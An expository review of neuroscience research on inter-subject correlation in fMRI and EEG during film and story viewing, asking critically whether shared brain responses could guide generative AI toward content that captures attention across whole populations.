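# Shared brain responses to media and the feasibility of capturing attention across whole populations

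## The question and the measurements behind it

When several people watch the same film, activity in some parts of their brains, but not others, rises and falls together. Neuroscientists have measured this shared activity since the early 2000s, mainly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. Their standard measure is inter-subject correlation (ISC), the correlation over time between different people's brain responses to the same stimulus, in the same brain region or signal component.

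If most viewers share a good part of their response to a video, someone might use that shared part to help make a video that holds nearly everyone's attention. Generative models, AI systems that produce text, images or video on request, could make such a video easier to find. Population-scale optimisation means making or selecting one item to capture attention in most of a large and varied audience. The alternative is tailoring, which uses the differences between viewers to make or select different items for different people or groups.

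### What counts as capturing attention

Attention capture here means getting people to start, continue or return to watching something. The evidence for it is behaviour, such as choices, viewing time and repeat views. Cohen, Henin and Parra (2017), in *Engaging narratives evoke similar neural activity and lead to similar time perception*, define engagement similarly, as the commitment of a scarce resource such as attention or time. To measure it, they use the fraction of an audience still watching at each moment to calculate the rate at which the remaining viewers leave, then invert that rate. If one per cent of the remaining viewers leave each second, engagement at that moment is 100 seconds, which is roughly how much longer the average viewer would stay if the rate held.

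Paying attention to something is different from liking it. People watch footage of disasters without enjoying it, and laboratory studies of attention have long used unpleasant material alongside pleasant material. In *Automatic attention to emotional stimuli*, Carretié, Hinojosa and colleagues (2004) recorded EEG from 37 people to study how positive, negative and unemotional pictures capture attention automatically. "Capture" here means an involuntary reaction to a picture, and the viewer's attention may move elsewhere a moment later.

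Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or intends to do, and a person can watch an entire political advertisement and then vote the other way. Compulsive use is harder to separate from attention capture, because both show up as long viewing times. Use is compulsive when people keep watching even though they would rather stop or watching harms them, and a viewing log does not record that. Evidence that a video captures attention therefore does not by itself show that people enjoy it, are persuaded by it or watch it compulsively.

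### Five links

The idea that brain data could guide the making of such content is really a chain of five claims.

1. Viewers respond alike: a substantial part of the brain response to a video is common to most of a large audience, and not just to a handful of students in a laboratory.
2. The shared response goes with attention: it grows when people attend and shrinks when their minds wander.
3. The shared response forecasts large audiences: recordings from a few dozen people carry information about what many thousands of others will watch.
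4. Software can predict the response without a scanner. The tool for this is an encoding model, which takes a stimulus such as a video and predicts the brain response to it.
5. A generator can raise the predicted response enough to change what people watch, in competition with other content.

Each claim in the chain needs its own kind of evidence, and one can hold while the next fails. Volunteers in a scanner may respond very similarly to a film that none of them would have chosen at home. An encoding model may accurately predict activity in visual cortex, although that activity may have little to do with whether anyone keeps watching. In the last link, the predicted response is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the outcome they want, and a generator may well find videos that raise the prediction without changing viewing time. The doubts also compound, so a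 reader who gave each link a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, would give the whole chain about 17 per cent.

The chain describes only one way to capture attention, though. A platform can also select content using logged viewing time, without measuring anyone's brain. If the chain failed, brain data would add little to capturing attention, but platforms might still be able to capture it.

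### What fMRI and EEG record

Active neurons use energy, and blood flow to the region increases. Haemoglobin has a different magnetic signature when it carries oxygen, and an MRI scanner can detect the difference. Researchers call the result the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. It changes by 5 per cent at most, and usually less, according to *Neurocinematics* (Hasson, Landesman and colleagues, 2008). The great strength of fMRI is that it maps the whole brain in three dimensions, with a resolution of less than a millimetre at best according to the review *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI*. This includes deep structures such as the nucleus accumbens, whose activity rises with the anticipation of reward.

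fMRI has poor time resolution because blood responds seconds after neurons do, and a typical study takes one image about every two seconds. Early models implied that the signal could not follow anything that repeated faster than about 0.15 times a second, but *The temporal specificity of BOLD fMRI* cites experiments in which it tracked stimuli at 0.75 times a second. Even so, the responses to a fast sequence of cuts in a trailer blur into one slow rise in the signal.

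The signal is also an indirect measure of neural activity, and researchers dispute how indirect it is. The Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026) describes two decades of findings that the relation between blood flow and neural activity varies with brain region and mental state. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) compared BOLD changes with estimates of oxygen consumption during several tasks. In about 40 per cent of the voxels (the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain) where the BOLD signal changed significantly, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction. The mismatch was most common in the default mode network, a set of regions that also takes part in following and remembering stories. The Technical University of Munich's statement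 *Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator* (2025) explains part of the mismatch by noting that some regions met extra demand by extracting more oxygen from an unchanged supply of blood. Critics who reanalysed the data attribute much of the mismatch to noise in the estimates of oxygen consumption.

The dispute matters less for ISC than for most uses of fMRI. ISC compares the same region in different people, so if the signal in some region falls when activity rises, and does so in everyone, the correlation between viewers is unchanged. The dispute matters more for studies that treat a rising signal in a reward region as rising activity.

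EEG has nearly the opposite strengths to fMRI. Electrodes on the scalp record voltages from neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, with millisecond precision. Most of the signal comes from neurons that lie side by side and point the same way, so their currents add up. A single neuron's signal is far too weak to detect. *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* estimates that a typical response at the scalp reflects millions of synapses, and *Mapping EEG Metrics to Human Affective and Cognitive Models* gives a figure of 10,000 to 100,000 synchronised neurons per electrode. Fluid, skull and scalp weaken the signal and spread it sideways, so a recording gives only a rough idea of where in the brain it arose. *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* treats localisation as something that fMRI can achieve and EEG cannot. EEG detects almost nothing from deep structures like the nucleus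 accumbens.

Both methods can also pick up shared behaviour that looks like shared brain activity. A well-edited film draws most viewers' eyes to the same spot at the same moment, and eye movements generate voltages that EEG picks up. Dmochowski, Sajda and colleagues (2012), in *Correlated components of ongoing EEG point to emotionally laden attention*, found eye-movement activity among their most correlated signals before they subtracted it. Breathing can cause a similar problem in fMRI, because it affects blood oxygen and some stimuli synchronise it across people.

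### Computing ISC

Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure for fMRI in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*. Everyone watches the same video, and the scanner triggers its start so that the recordings line up in time. The researchers align the brain images so that a given voxel is in roughly the same place in every brain. They then extract that voxel's signal over time and compute the Pearson correlation between different people's signals. A value of 1 means that two signals rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Because the Pearson correlation rescales both signals, it depends, noise aside, on the timing and shape of a response and not on its size.

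With more than two viewers, researchers can correlate responses in two ways, which produce different results from the same data. In the pairwise form, they correlate every viewer with every other and average the results; 20 viewers make 190 pairs. In the leave-one-out form, they correlate each viewer with the average time course of all the others, which gives 20 values for 20 viewers.

Neither form requires a theory of how the brain should respond at each moment of the film, because one viewer's response serves as the prediction for another's. ISC therefore suits films and stories, which are too complicated to break down into the repeated trials of a conventional experiment. But it needs a fair amount of data: Nastase and colleagues recommend stretches of at least 30 to 60 images, or one to two minutes at one image every two seconds. A 15-second advertisement yields seven or eight images,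 far too few for a stable correlation on its own.

To interpret the result, Nastase and colleagues split the signal from a voxel into three parts. The shared part is a response to the stimulus that is common to the group. For example, auditory cortex follows the sound of the words in much the same way in everyone. The idiosyncratic part is a response to the stimulus that is particular to one person, such as when a scene brings back a personal memory. The rest is noise, which includes the effects of head movements, breathing and unrelated thoughts. Only the shared part correlates between people, so ISC does not detect the idiosyncratic part.

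Researchers detect the idiosyncratic part of a person's response by showing them the same stimulus twice and correlating the two responses. This intra-subject correlation reflects any response that repeats, whether or not other people share it. The method is imperfect because people habituate to a film they have already seen, and a private reaction that comes at a different moment the second time is counted as noise.

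### A worked example

Suppose that in some region the shared part makes up 0.2 of the variance of each viewer's signal, the idiosyncratic part 0.3 and noise the remaining 0.5. Suppose also that the three parts are independent, that the idiosyncratic parts of different viewers are unrelated, and that the idiosyncratic part repeats exactly on a second viewing. The correlations then follow by arithmetic. (Measured shares vary a great deal from region to region.)

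| Signals correlated | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two different viewers (pairwise ISC) | 0.2 / 1 | 0.20 |
| One viewer, first and second viewing | (0.2 + 0.3) / 1 | 0.50 |
| One viewer and the average of 19 others | 0.2 / √(0.2 + 0.8/19) | 0.41 |
| One viewer and the average of an infinite group | 0.2 / √0.2 | 0.45 |
| The average of 20 viewers and the average of 20 others | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/20) | 0.83 |

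The leave-one-out values are higher because averaging cancels most of what the viewers do not share. In an average over 19 people, the shared 0.2 of the variance remains, while the other 0.8 shrinks to 0.8/19, or about 0.04. The left-out viewer's responses are still as noisy and idiosyncratic as before, so the correlation cannot exceed about 0.45, the square root of 0.2, however large the group. When half the variance is shared, Nastase and colleagues give values of about 0.5 for the pairwise form and about 0.71 for the leave-one-out form. An ISC of 0.45 in one paper and 0.20 in another may therefore reflect the same degree of shared response.

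When both sides of the comparison are averages, the effect is more dramatic. Two groups of 20 correlate at 0.83, and a graph of their two curves would suggest that the film had everyone in its grip. Yet four fifths of what happens in that region of any single viewer is something else. For forecasting, this is good news, since a forecaster wants to know about the total audience, and idiosyncratic reactions cancel in a total as well. It is no help to someone who wants one video to hold nearly every individual, because individuals do not watch as averages. (Nor does a shared part of 0.2 mean that a fifth of the viewers respond alike. It is a fraction of the signal in each of them.)

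Noise complicates comparisons between studies. If a better scanner halved the noise in the example, pairwise ISC would rise from 0.20 to about 0.27 and intra-subject correlation from 0.50 to 0.67, even though no one's brain responses had changed. Their ratio would stay at 0.4, meaning that 40 per cent of the repeatable response is common to the group. This ratio is often more informative than ISC alone, but it requires a second viewing.

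### How EEG studies find the shared signal

EEG needs an extra step because each electrode records a mix of many sources, and a weak shared response spread over the whole head can be too faint to detect at any single electrode. EEG researchers therefore first look for a weighted combination of electrodes whose output correlates as strongly as possible between viewers. Dmochowski and colleagues introduced this technique, called correlated components analysis, for this purpose.

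A simplified case with two electrodes shows the logic. Suppose that the first electrode records a shared signal plus a private one, and the second records the same shared signal minus the private one. If the two signals are equally strong, two viewers correlate at only 0.5 at either electrode. Add the electrodes together, and the private signal cancels: the sum correlates perfectly between viewers. Subtract one from the other and only the private signal remains, which does not correlate at all. Real recordings have dozens of electrodes and nobody knows the right weights in advance, so the algorithm searches for the weights that maximise

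ISC = (covariance between viewers) / ((N − 1) × covariance within viewers),

where N is the number of viewers and each covariance is a sum, over all ordered pairs of viewers in the first case and over all viewers in the second. Parra, Haufe and Dmochowski (2018), in *Correlated Components Analysis*, show that this is an eigenvalue problem, a standard type of matrix equation with an exact solution. The solution consists of a ranked series of components. The first has the highest ISC that any weighting can achieve, and each later one has the highest ISC still available to a signal uncorrelated with those before it. *Memorable Audiovisual Narratives Synchronize Sensory and Supramodal Neural Responses* likens the components to virtual sensors.

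An algorithm that searches for correlation will find some even in pure noise, so its results need to be tested on data that played no part in the search. Parra and colleagues ran such a test on 64-electrode EEG recordings from 18 people who had watched a 197-second video. With one set of weights for everybody, three components passed a significance test. A more flexible method, which fits separate weights to each viewer, reached higher correlations on the data used for fitting, but only one of its components passed, and its correlations dropped substantially on held-back stretches of the recording. Because the held-back data came from the same people, the test shows whether a component generalises across time, but not whether it generalises across a population.

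The correlations are small. Parra and colleagues give a typical value of about 0.05, which is statistically solid and stable from one session to the next. By the arithmetic above, that leaves 95 per cent of even the best-chosen signal unshared, but the averages of two groups of 20 such viewers would correlate at about 0.51. Published values are also hard to compare. Some studies, including *Learning Desire Is Predicted by Similar Neural Processing of Naturalistic Educational Materials*, add up the correlations of the three strongest components. Weights fitted afresh to each experiment also define a slightly different signal each time, so *Attentional state, not trait, predicts test performance in video-based learning* fits the weights to one experiment and applies them to the others.

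### What a high or low value leaves open

A high ISC means that one viewer's response can be predicted from another's. Hasson and colleagues call this a film's "control" over its viewers, by which they explicitly mean only a reliable and predictable sequence of brain states. The word is still unfortunate, because it suggests that the viewers could not have looked away.

ISC also does not show whether a response is pleasant. Dmochowski and colleagues showed people six minutes of an Alfred Hitchcock television episode twice and correlated each person's brain activity across the two viewings. The correlation peaked at moments of suspense, tension or surprise, often during close-ups of a revolver that a small boy thinks is a toy but the audience knows is loaded. Shared delight could produce the same peak. ISC does not show whether activity rose or fell either, because a region that becomes less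 active at the same moments in every viewer correlates just as well as one that becomes more active.

Low ISC values are even harder to interpret. Hasson and colleagues point out that viewers' responses may fail to correlate because the viewers are daydreaming, or because a demanding art film absorbs each of them in a different way. A producer who selected videos for high ISC would reject both kinds. Intra-subject correlation can, in principle, separate the two cases. If the shared part is 0.05 in both audiences, but the idiosyncratic part is 0.05 in the daydreaming audience and 0.45 in the absorbed one, ISC is 0.05 for both, while intra-subject correlation is 0.10 for the daydreaming audience and 0.50 for the absorbed one. In practice, this measure requires a second viewing, and Dmochowski and colleagues found that neural correlation fell significantly when people saw a clip again, so a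 low figure may only mean that the film has lost its surprise.

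## Film and story viewing in the scanner: what viewers' brains do alike

The evidence that viewers respond alike begins with *Intersubject Synchronization of Cortical Activity During Natural Vision* (2004), in which Hasson, Nir and colleagues scanned five people while they watched 30 uninterrupted minutes of Sergio Leone's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. The viewers could look wherever they liked, and their only task was to recount the plot afterwards. In *Uncovering a Timescale Hierarchy by Studying the Brain in a Natural Context* (2025), Hasson recalls that the team expected brain activity to differ widely between viewers because each would watch and interpret the film in their own way.

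Across the ten possible pairs of the five viewers, an average of 29 per cent of the surface of the cortex correlated significantly, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between pairs. The correlated regions included visual and auditory cortex, as expected, but also association areas, which combine information from different sources. The supramarginal and angular gyri, in the parietal lobe, and prefrontal areas consistently failed to correlate.

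Scanner noise or image processing might have produced such correlations. To check, the researchers scanned five people who lay in the dark with their eyes closed for ten minutes, and found almost no correlation between their responses. Hasson and colleagues later reported a second control, in which viewers watched different segments of the same film and their responses again did not correlate. This control is more informative because everyone in it was awake and watching a western, so the shared response must follow particular events on the screen.

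Part of the agreement between viewers came from a wave of activity that ran through much of the cortex at once. The wave peaked at gunshots, explosions and sudden plot turns, which suggests arousal or attention, although Hasson and colleagues also considered that complicated scenes may need more processing everywhere. After they subtracted the wave, 24 per cent of the cortex still correlated between viewers, so most of the agreement was specific to particular regions. To find out what each region followed, they checked what was on screen when its activity was highest. A region that responds to faces in conventional experiments peaked almost exclusively at close-ups of faces. In a region involved in touch, 15 of the 16 highest peaks came when a character was doing something delicate with their hands, a pattern nobody had thought to look for.

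### Four films compared

The western is a tightly edited commercial film, and Hasson and colleagues wanted to know whether any moving picture would have the same effect. They compared ten-minute recordings of viewers' brain responses to four videos, using the same equipment and procedures for each recording. High ISC covered over 65 per cent of the cortex for *Bang! You're Dead*, the Hitchcock episode with the boy and the loaded revolver. It covered 45 per cent for the western, 18 per cent for an episode of Larry David's comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, and less than 5 per cent for a fixed, unedited shot of a Sunday morning concert in a New York park. The park video still aligned viewers' responses in some visual and auditory areas, but in little of the rest of the cortex.

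The ranking is consistent with the idea that careful direction makes viewers respond alike, but it is weak evidence because there was only one example of each style and the four examples differed in almost everything else. Hasson and colleagues suggest that the comedy may have scored low because its makers often film without a script, but the reason may instead be that people find different things funny. The recordings came from several unrelated experiments, and the researchers concede that the selection might look arbitrary to a film scholar.

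Hasson and colleagues thought that some real-life events, such as a good lecture or basketball game, might align people's brain responses much better than the park video did. Hasson has since reported high ISC among people listening to ordinary speakers tell personal stories, so high ISC evidently doesn't require an expensive production.

These percentages measure the share of the cortex in which ISC passes a statistical threshold, not the strength of the correlation. For the western, that share was 45 per cent in the 2008 comparison. Hasson and colleagues also report a mean ISC of 0.45 during the same film for the face region, a small part of the cortex, but the match between the two numbers is a coincidence. During the Hitchcock episode, ISC averaged 0.67 in early auditory cortex and 0.24 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in planning and reasoning, where it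 rose above 0.48 for about two minutes. If both regions pass the threshold, equal areas of each add the same amount to the percentage.

A film could therefore exceed the threshold in more of the cortex than another film, yet have a lower average ISC. If the threshold is 0.19, a film that produces an ISC of 0.25 throughout the cortex scores 100 per cent. A film that produces 0.60 in half of the cortex and 0.10 in the other half scores only 50 per cent, even though its average ISC is higher (0.35 against 0.25).

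The threshold depends on the length of the recording. With one image every two seconds, and if successive images were independent, two viewers' signals would have to correlate at about 0.19 in a ten-minute scan, but only 0.11 in a 30-minute scan, to reach a level that occurs by chance once in a thousand times. Successive fMRI images are not independent, so the real thresholds are higher. A longer excerpt can therefore produce a larger percentage even when viewers are no more alike, which is a good reason for cutting all four recordings to ten minutes. The western's figure went from 29 per cent in 2004 to 45 per cent in 2008, but the scanner, recording length and statistics were different. Researchers can use such percentages to rank films within one study, but comparisons across studies mean little.

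### Shuffled and backward films

Viewers' brains can respond alike to a film because everyone sees the same shots or because everyone follows the same story. To separate these effects, Hasson and colleagues cut silent Charlie Chaplin films into pieces and shuffled them. The pieces were single shots (about 4 seconds) in one version, runs of three or four shots (about 12 seconds) in another, and runs of eight to ten shots (about 36 seconds) in a third. Only the order of the images differed between versions.

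| Shortest pieces that still gave a reliable response | Regions |
|---|---|
| About 4 seconds | Primary visual cortex; the motion-sensitive area MT+ |
| About 12 seconds | Regions that respond to objects, faces and places; the superior temporal sulcus; the precuneus |
| About 36 seconds | The lateral sulcus; the temporo-parietal junction; the frontal eye field |

Visual cortex responded as reliably to the shuffled shots as to the intact film. The temporo-parietal junction, which other research links to working out what people believe and intend, responded reliably only to long coherent stretches. Hasson and colleagues call the span over which a region accumulates information its temporal receptive window, by analogy with the patch of the visual field to which a visual neuron responds.

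This result is a problem for scoring videos by how closely viewers' visual cortex responses align, because a film shuffled into nonsense would score as well as the original. It also suggests that even a well-made clip of a few seconds gives the regions with long windows little to integrate.

The researchers also played films backwards. Carvalho and Kriegeskorte (2008), in *The Arrow of Time*, an independent commentary on the study, compare this to turning a picture of a face upside down. Every frame is still there, adjacent frames stay adjacent, and objects move at the same speeds, but the sequence never occurs in nature. Visual cortex again responded reliably, but reliability fell sharply in the precuneus, lateral sulcus, temporo-parietal junction and frontal eye field, and viewers gave wrong and widely differing accounts of the plot. Their gaze agreed about as well as it did for the forward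 films, so the drop in reliability was probably not due to people looking away.

According to Carvalho and Kriegeskorte, these regions were about as active during the backward films as during the forward ones, and sometimes more so. Perhaps viewers were working harder to understand what they saw. But the activity rose and fell less reliably, and the commentary suggests that higher regions may at times disengage from the outside world and follow a dynamic of their own. When brain data are used to judge a video, then, an active region may be responding to something other than the video.

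The shuffling experiment is limited as evidence about audiences because it measured how closely each viewer's responses matched across two viewings of the same version (intra-subject correlation), which private reactions can raise as well as shared ones. *Topographic mapping of a hierarchy of temporal receptive windows* (2011), a follow-up with a spoken story, compared listeners with one another instead. The researchers shuffled the story's words, sentences or paragraphs, and also played it backwards. Early auditory cortex responded alike across listeners in every version, while some parietal and frontal areas responded reliably only to intact paragraphs in a meaningful order.

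*A versatile software package for inter-subject correlation based analyses of fMRI* describes an analysis of 12 people who watched 36 minutes of the drama *Crash*. The researchers split the brain signal into frequency bands, from slow to fast fluctuations. Activity in visual areas correlated between viewers in every band, in temporal areas in all but the fastest, and in frontal areas only in the two slowest.

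Blank and Fedorenko (2020), in *No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows*, did not find the expected gradation of timescales within the core language network, a set of left frontal and temporal regions that specialise in language. Their result doesn't affect the contrast between auditory cortex and the story-following regions, but it is evidence against a smooth gradation through every region in between.

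Longer pieces of film usually contain more shots, characters and changes of view, so the original experiment could not show whether a region's response depended on more time or more content. Mecklenbrauck and Schubotz (2026), in *Time points or plot points*, tried to separate the two with 48 viewers of *Forrest Gump*. They showed still frames from either single shots or whole scenes, without sound, at three per second in segments of 4, 12 or 36 seconds. Content had an effect independently of time. Frames from whole scenes produced higher ISC than frames from single shots in several areas, especially those that process the layout of places.

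ISC also depended on segment length. It was higher at 12 seconds than at 4 in several regions associated with places and memory, but no region had higher ISC at 36 seconds than at 12, and many had lower. Mecklenbrauck and Schubotz suggest that minds may wander when a long segment has no change of setting. The choice of material could also have produced this result by chance, because each condition used different parts of the film and a 36-second condition contained only six segments. All the viewers had also watched the whole film two days earlier, so they could fill in missing context from memory. The experiment casts doubt on 36 seconds as a meaningful boundary, but much less on the broader finding, since ISC spread from visual areas into parietal, temporal and frontal ones in a similar overall pattern to the one from 2008.

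### Silent film and spoken story

Brain regions that process a story, not just its sights or sounds, should respond similarly among people watching the same film and among people listening to the same audiobook. Hasson and colleagues compared responses to Chaplin's *City Lights*, with its soundtrack removed, and an audiobook of *Alice in Wonderland*. Activity in visual cortex correlated between people only for the film, and activity in auditory cortex only for the audiobook. Three areas correlated for both: the superior temporal sulcus, the temporo-parietal junction and part of the left intraparietal sulcus. All three combine information from several senses, and the researchers suggest that they process sequences of events and human interactions in any format.

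The comparison shows that activity in the same brain areas aligns across audience members in both formats. Because the film and the book told different stories, it can't show whether a scene produces the same rise and fall in activity on film as in a book. Testing that would require one story told in both formats.

### What "control" means

Hasson and colleagues define control modestly, as a reliable sequence of brain states. But they assume that mental states are tightly tied to brain states, and so treat control over brain states as equivalent, for their purposes, to control over viewers' "percepts, emotions, thoughts, attitudes, etc." This claim goes well beyond the data. A voxel's time course coarsely summarizes the activity of a great many neurons, and even in the face region, more than half of the signal was not shared. Two people can follow the same plot moment by moment and form opposite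 opinions of the hero, and the experiments did not measure attitudes.

A narrower reading holds up better. In a set of slides on the work, Hasson and colleagues describe a film's effectiveness as its "level of experimental control", roughly how much the choice of stimulus determines the response. A flashing light has excellent control over visual cortex in this sense, even though hardly anyone would want to watch one for ten minutes.

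The four-film article is also inconsistent about what its percentages measure. Hasson and colleagues call the share of cortex with high ISC a film's "collective engagement power", but they also warn that an absorbing art film may score low. This warning is plausible but untested, since none of the four items was an art film and the comparison did not measure how absorbed anyone was. They cite the critic André Bazin, who distrusted heavy editing because it presses one message on everybody, and who preferred long takes that let viewers draw their own conclusions. A director of Bazin's school would regard low ISC in the higher regions as a success.

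At the other end of the scale, the researchers suspect that directors who are afraid of losing their audience explain too much, and they cite Leni Riefenstahl's Nazi propaganda films as an example of tight aesthetic control used for political ends. They conclude that similarity of response is not the central measure of a film's quality. The four-film comparison also can't show whether ISC predicts ticket sales, which a studio might care about instead of quality, because it did not compare ISC with audience size.

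### Larger audiences

Five viewers are a very small sample. The participants in the 2008 comparison were college students, with a fairly even split of men and women, and about 30 per cent belonged to minorities. Hasson and colleagues note that the students were close in age and all experienced film viewers, so one would expect them to interpret these films in much the same way.

Samples have since become much larger and wider in age. Schmälzle and Grall, in *The Coupled Brains of Captivated Audiences*, analysed the responses of 494 people to a suspenseful film, giving 121,771 possible pairs of viewers, compared with ten in the first experiment. *A partially nested cortical hierarchy of neural states underlies event segmentation* used recordings of 265 adults aged 18 to 50, from a general-population cohort, who watched an eight-minute cut of *Bang! You're Dead* that, according to the article,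 had already been shown to synchronise viewers. Reusing such a film is a reasonable way to test whether agreement extends to more people, but not whether it extends to other films.

*Convergent Audience Brain Responses During Movie Viewing* compared brain scans of 200 young Australians (100 pairs of twins) and 33 people in Boston aged 12 or over, all watching the Pixar short *Partly Cloudy*. The same regions tended to have high inter-subject correlation (ISC) in both groups, and several statistical methods gave practically identical results. Twins resembled each other more than unrelated pairs did. The scanners ran at different speeds and the film started at slightly different moments, so the researchers had to improvise to line up the Australian and American signals directly. Where they did line them up, the time courses were also similar.

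In the same study, ISC was low in the subcortical regions, the structures beneath the cortex, which include the reward-related nucleus accumbens. Reward responses may differ between people, or the signal from there may just be noisy. In either case, the strong agreement in these studies is in the cortex.

Even within the cortex, the extent of synchrony depends on the film and the method. *Inter-Subject Synchronization of Prefrontal Cortex Hemodynamic Activity During Natural Viewing* reported synchrony during a film clip in the prefrontal areas that did not correlate in 2004. Hudson (2020) scanned 37 people during feature-length horror films and found that sustained fear raised ISC. The result held in a second experiment with different people and a different stimulus.

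Researchers have improved their choice of participants more than their choice of material. Hitchcock, Pixar and feature-length horror are all professional work made to hold an audience's attention, so responses to them are weak evidence of how people respond to the average upload to a video platform. Researchers have also kept the viewing conditions of the first experiment. Volunteers lie still in a scanner with nothing else to watch, and the 265 adults were told to watch, listen and pay attention. Participants in the experiment with the western could stop the film and leave at any time, but leaving a brain scan takes much more resolve than swiping to the next video.

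## Repeat viewings and group comparisons: what differs between viewers

A single viewing of a film shows how much of the response people share, but not whether the rest is personal or noise. Scanning more people doesn't resolve this, but showing the same people the film again does, because personal responses should recur and noise should not. The distinction matters to anyone who wants one video to hold a whole population's attention, because a large personal component, unlike measurement noise, would mean that the same scene affects people differently.

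Feilong, Huckins and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Individual Differences in Brain Responses during Naturalistic Movie Viewing*, analysed fMRI recordings of 100 people who watched the same 30 minutes of *Whiplash*, a drama about a jazz drummer and his teacher, on two occasions about a year apart. They kept the 90 people with the best data. Throughout the cortex, one person's two viewings correlated more strongly, on average, than viewings by two different people. The researchers then divided the signal at each point into shared, idiosyncratic and noise variance. In visual and auditory cortex the shared part was larger than the idiosyncratic part. In much of the rest of the cortex the idiosyncratic part was larger, above all in the lateral and medial prefrontal cortex. (The medial part combines the value of something with personal considerations.)

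Activity in prefrontal areas did not correlate between viewers of the western in 2004, but the repeat viewings suggest that these areas do respond to films, in a way that recurs within a person and differs between people. How strongly the response recurs is less clear. Feilong and colleagues report high values almost everywhere for Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of reliability, but alpha describes the average of the two recordings, not either one alone. With two viewings, alpha is 2r/(1 + r), where r is the intra-subject correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 gives an alpha of 0.46.

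The three-part division can misclassify responses in two ways. First, it counts any genuine response that changed during the year as noise, and a change in understanding can be enough to change a response. In *Narrative "twist" shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features*, Sava-Segal, Grall and Finn (2026) played people the same story twice. A twist in the middle led listeners to understand the opening differently the second time, and their brain responses shifted too. Second, the idiosyncratic part includes the effects of any stable physical difference between people. For instance, blood flow responds faster in some brains than in others, and the same information may be processed in slightly different places.

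### The same information in a different place

Standard methods line up brains by their anatomy, such as the folds of the cortex, which leaves small differences in functional layout. For example, voxel 1 might respond to faces and voxel 2 to buildings in one viewer, and the reverse in another. If faces and buildings appear at unrelated times, the two viewers' signals won't correlate at either voxel, even though both brains respond to the same things. Swapping the second viewer's voxels would raise both correlations to 1, noise aside.

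Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, describe a method that extends this swap to real brains, where each voxel responds to a mixture of things. Each viewer's data form a table B, with one row for each moment of the film and one column for each voxel. For each viewer, the algorithm finds a matrix R that remixes the columns, so that all the remixed tables come as close as possible to their average M:

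minimise Σ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖, where M = (1/N) Σ BᵢRᵢ.

In the usual version, R can rotate or reflect the data but not stretch them, so the patterns that two moments produce in a viewer's brain are as similar after the remixing as before. For whole-cortex analyses, the researchers mix only voxels that lie near each other. As in correlated components analysis, they test the result on data not used in the fitting, usually another part of the film.

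Hyperalignment nearly doubled ISC in one film experiment that Haxby and colleagues review. In *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, which used 18 viewers, leave-one-out ISC averaged over the cortex rose from 0.077 to 0.151. By the arithmetic of the earlier worked example, a region with these values would have a shared part of about 2 per cent of each viewer's signal before hyperalignment and about 5 per cent after it.

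A harder test is to work out which short segment of a film someone was watching by comparing their brain patterns with other people's. With more than a thousand segments to choose from, chance performance is below 0.1 per cent. Haxby and colleagues give an average accuracy of 1.0 per cent for small patches of cortex after anatomical alignment, and 13.7 per cent after hyperalignment. Much of what looks like disagreement between viewers is therefore a difference in where the brain handles the information. (Some of the gain may have another cause, since each remixed signal is a weighted sum of several voxels, which can average out noise.)

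Feilong and colleagues aligned the *Whiplash* viewers by anatomy alone, and they note that their analysis can't separate differences in layout from differences in content. Their idiosyncratic share is therefore an upper limit on how differently people experienced the film. Layout doesn't matter to a producer, because a viewer whose face-responsive voxels lie two millimetres further forward still sees a face, so estimates made after hyperalignment are more relevant for predicting how people will react to a video. Viewers still differ after hyperalignment, though. In the 18-viewer study, ISC in the medial prefrontal cortex was low, and the researchers suggest that such regions may mainly process things unrelated to the film.

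Feilong, Nastase and colleagues (2023), in *The individualized neural tuning model*, estimated how much people differ in the layout and the responses together. They made two maps for each person, from different parts of a film, showing how strongly every point on the cortex follows each of a set of common response patterns. In two datasets, two maps of the same person correlated at about 0.8, and maps of different people at 0.50 to 0.54. The gap was wide enough to identify every participant correctly. Yet the ratio of these correlations implies that about two thirds of what is repeatable in such a map is common to different people. The paper describes the differences between people as smaller than the commonalities.

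This need not contradict the *Whiplash* result, because the two analyses measure different things. The map summarises how a person's cortex responds across a range of scenes, while the *Whiplash* analysis followed the signal at each point through one film. Two people may have similar maps and still respond differently to a given moment, such as when the teacher throws a chair at a drummer.

### Differences that persist from film to film

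Stable differences between people also appear across different films. Han and Bonner (2025), in *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, analysed recordings of 43 people who each watched four films with very different content. They broke down the responses in visual regions, and in some parietal and cingulate regions, into "dimensions", which are patterns of activity across many voxels. The leading dimensions are coarse and explain much of the response, while later ones are finer and explain less.

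Han and Bonner then found that two people who differed along a dimension during one pair of films also differed along it during the other pair. This was true for more than a hundred dimensions, although the differences were most reliable in the leading ones, and it held after the researchers removed what ordinary voxel-by-voxel ISC could explain. After watching, the participants described the films from memory, and pairs with more similar brain patterns gave more similar descriptions. In the higher regions, this link held even for the finer patterns, but in early visual cortex the finer patterns no longer predicted the descriptions once the researchers accounted for ISC.

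Viewers differ along more than one or two dimensions, which makes it harder to sort an audience into a few types. But the later dimensions explain very little of the response, and Han and Bonner linked them to recall, not to enjoyment or viewing time. These differences may therefore be too small to matter commercially, even if they are reliable.

Part of the variation between viewers is genetic. *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity* (Gruskin, Vieira and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) used scans of 178 people aged 22 to 36, most of them twins, taken while they watched a series of film clips. Identical twins' responses were 59 per cent more similar than those of unrelated people of the same age and gender, and 24 per cent more similar than those of fraternal twins. The comparison with fraternal twins is better evidence for genes because fraternal twins, like identical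 twins, usually grow up together.

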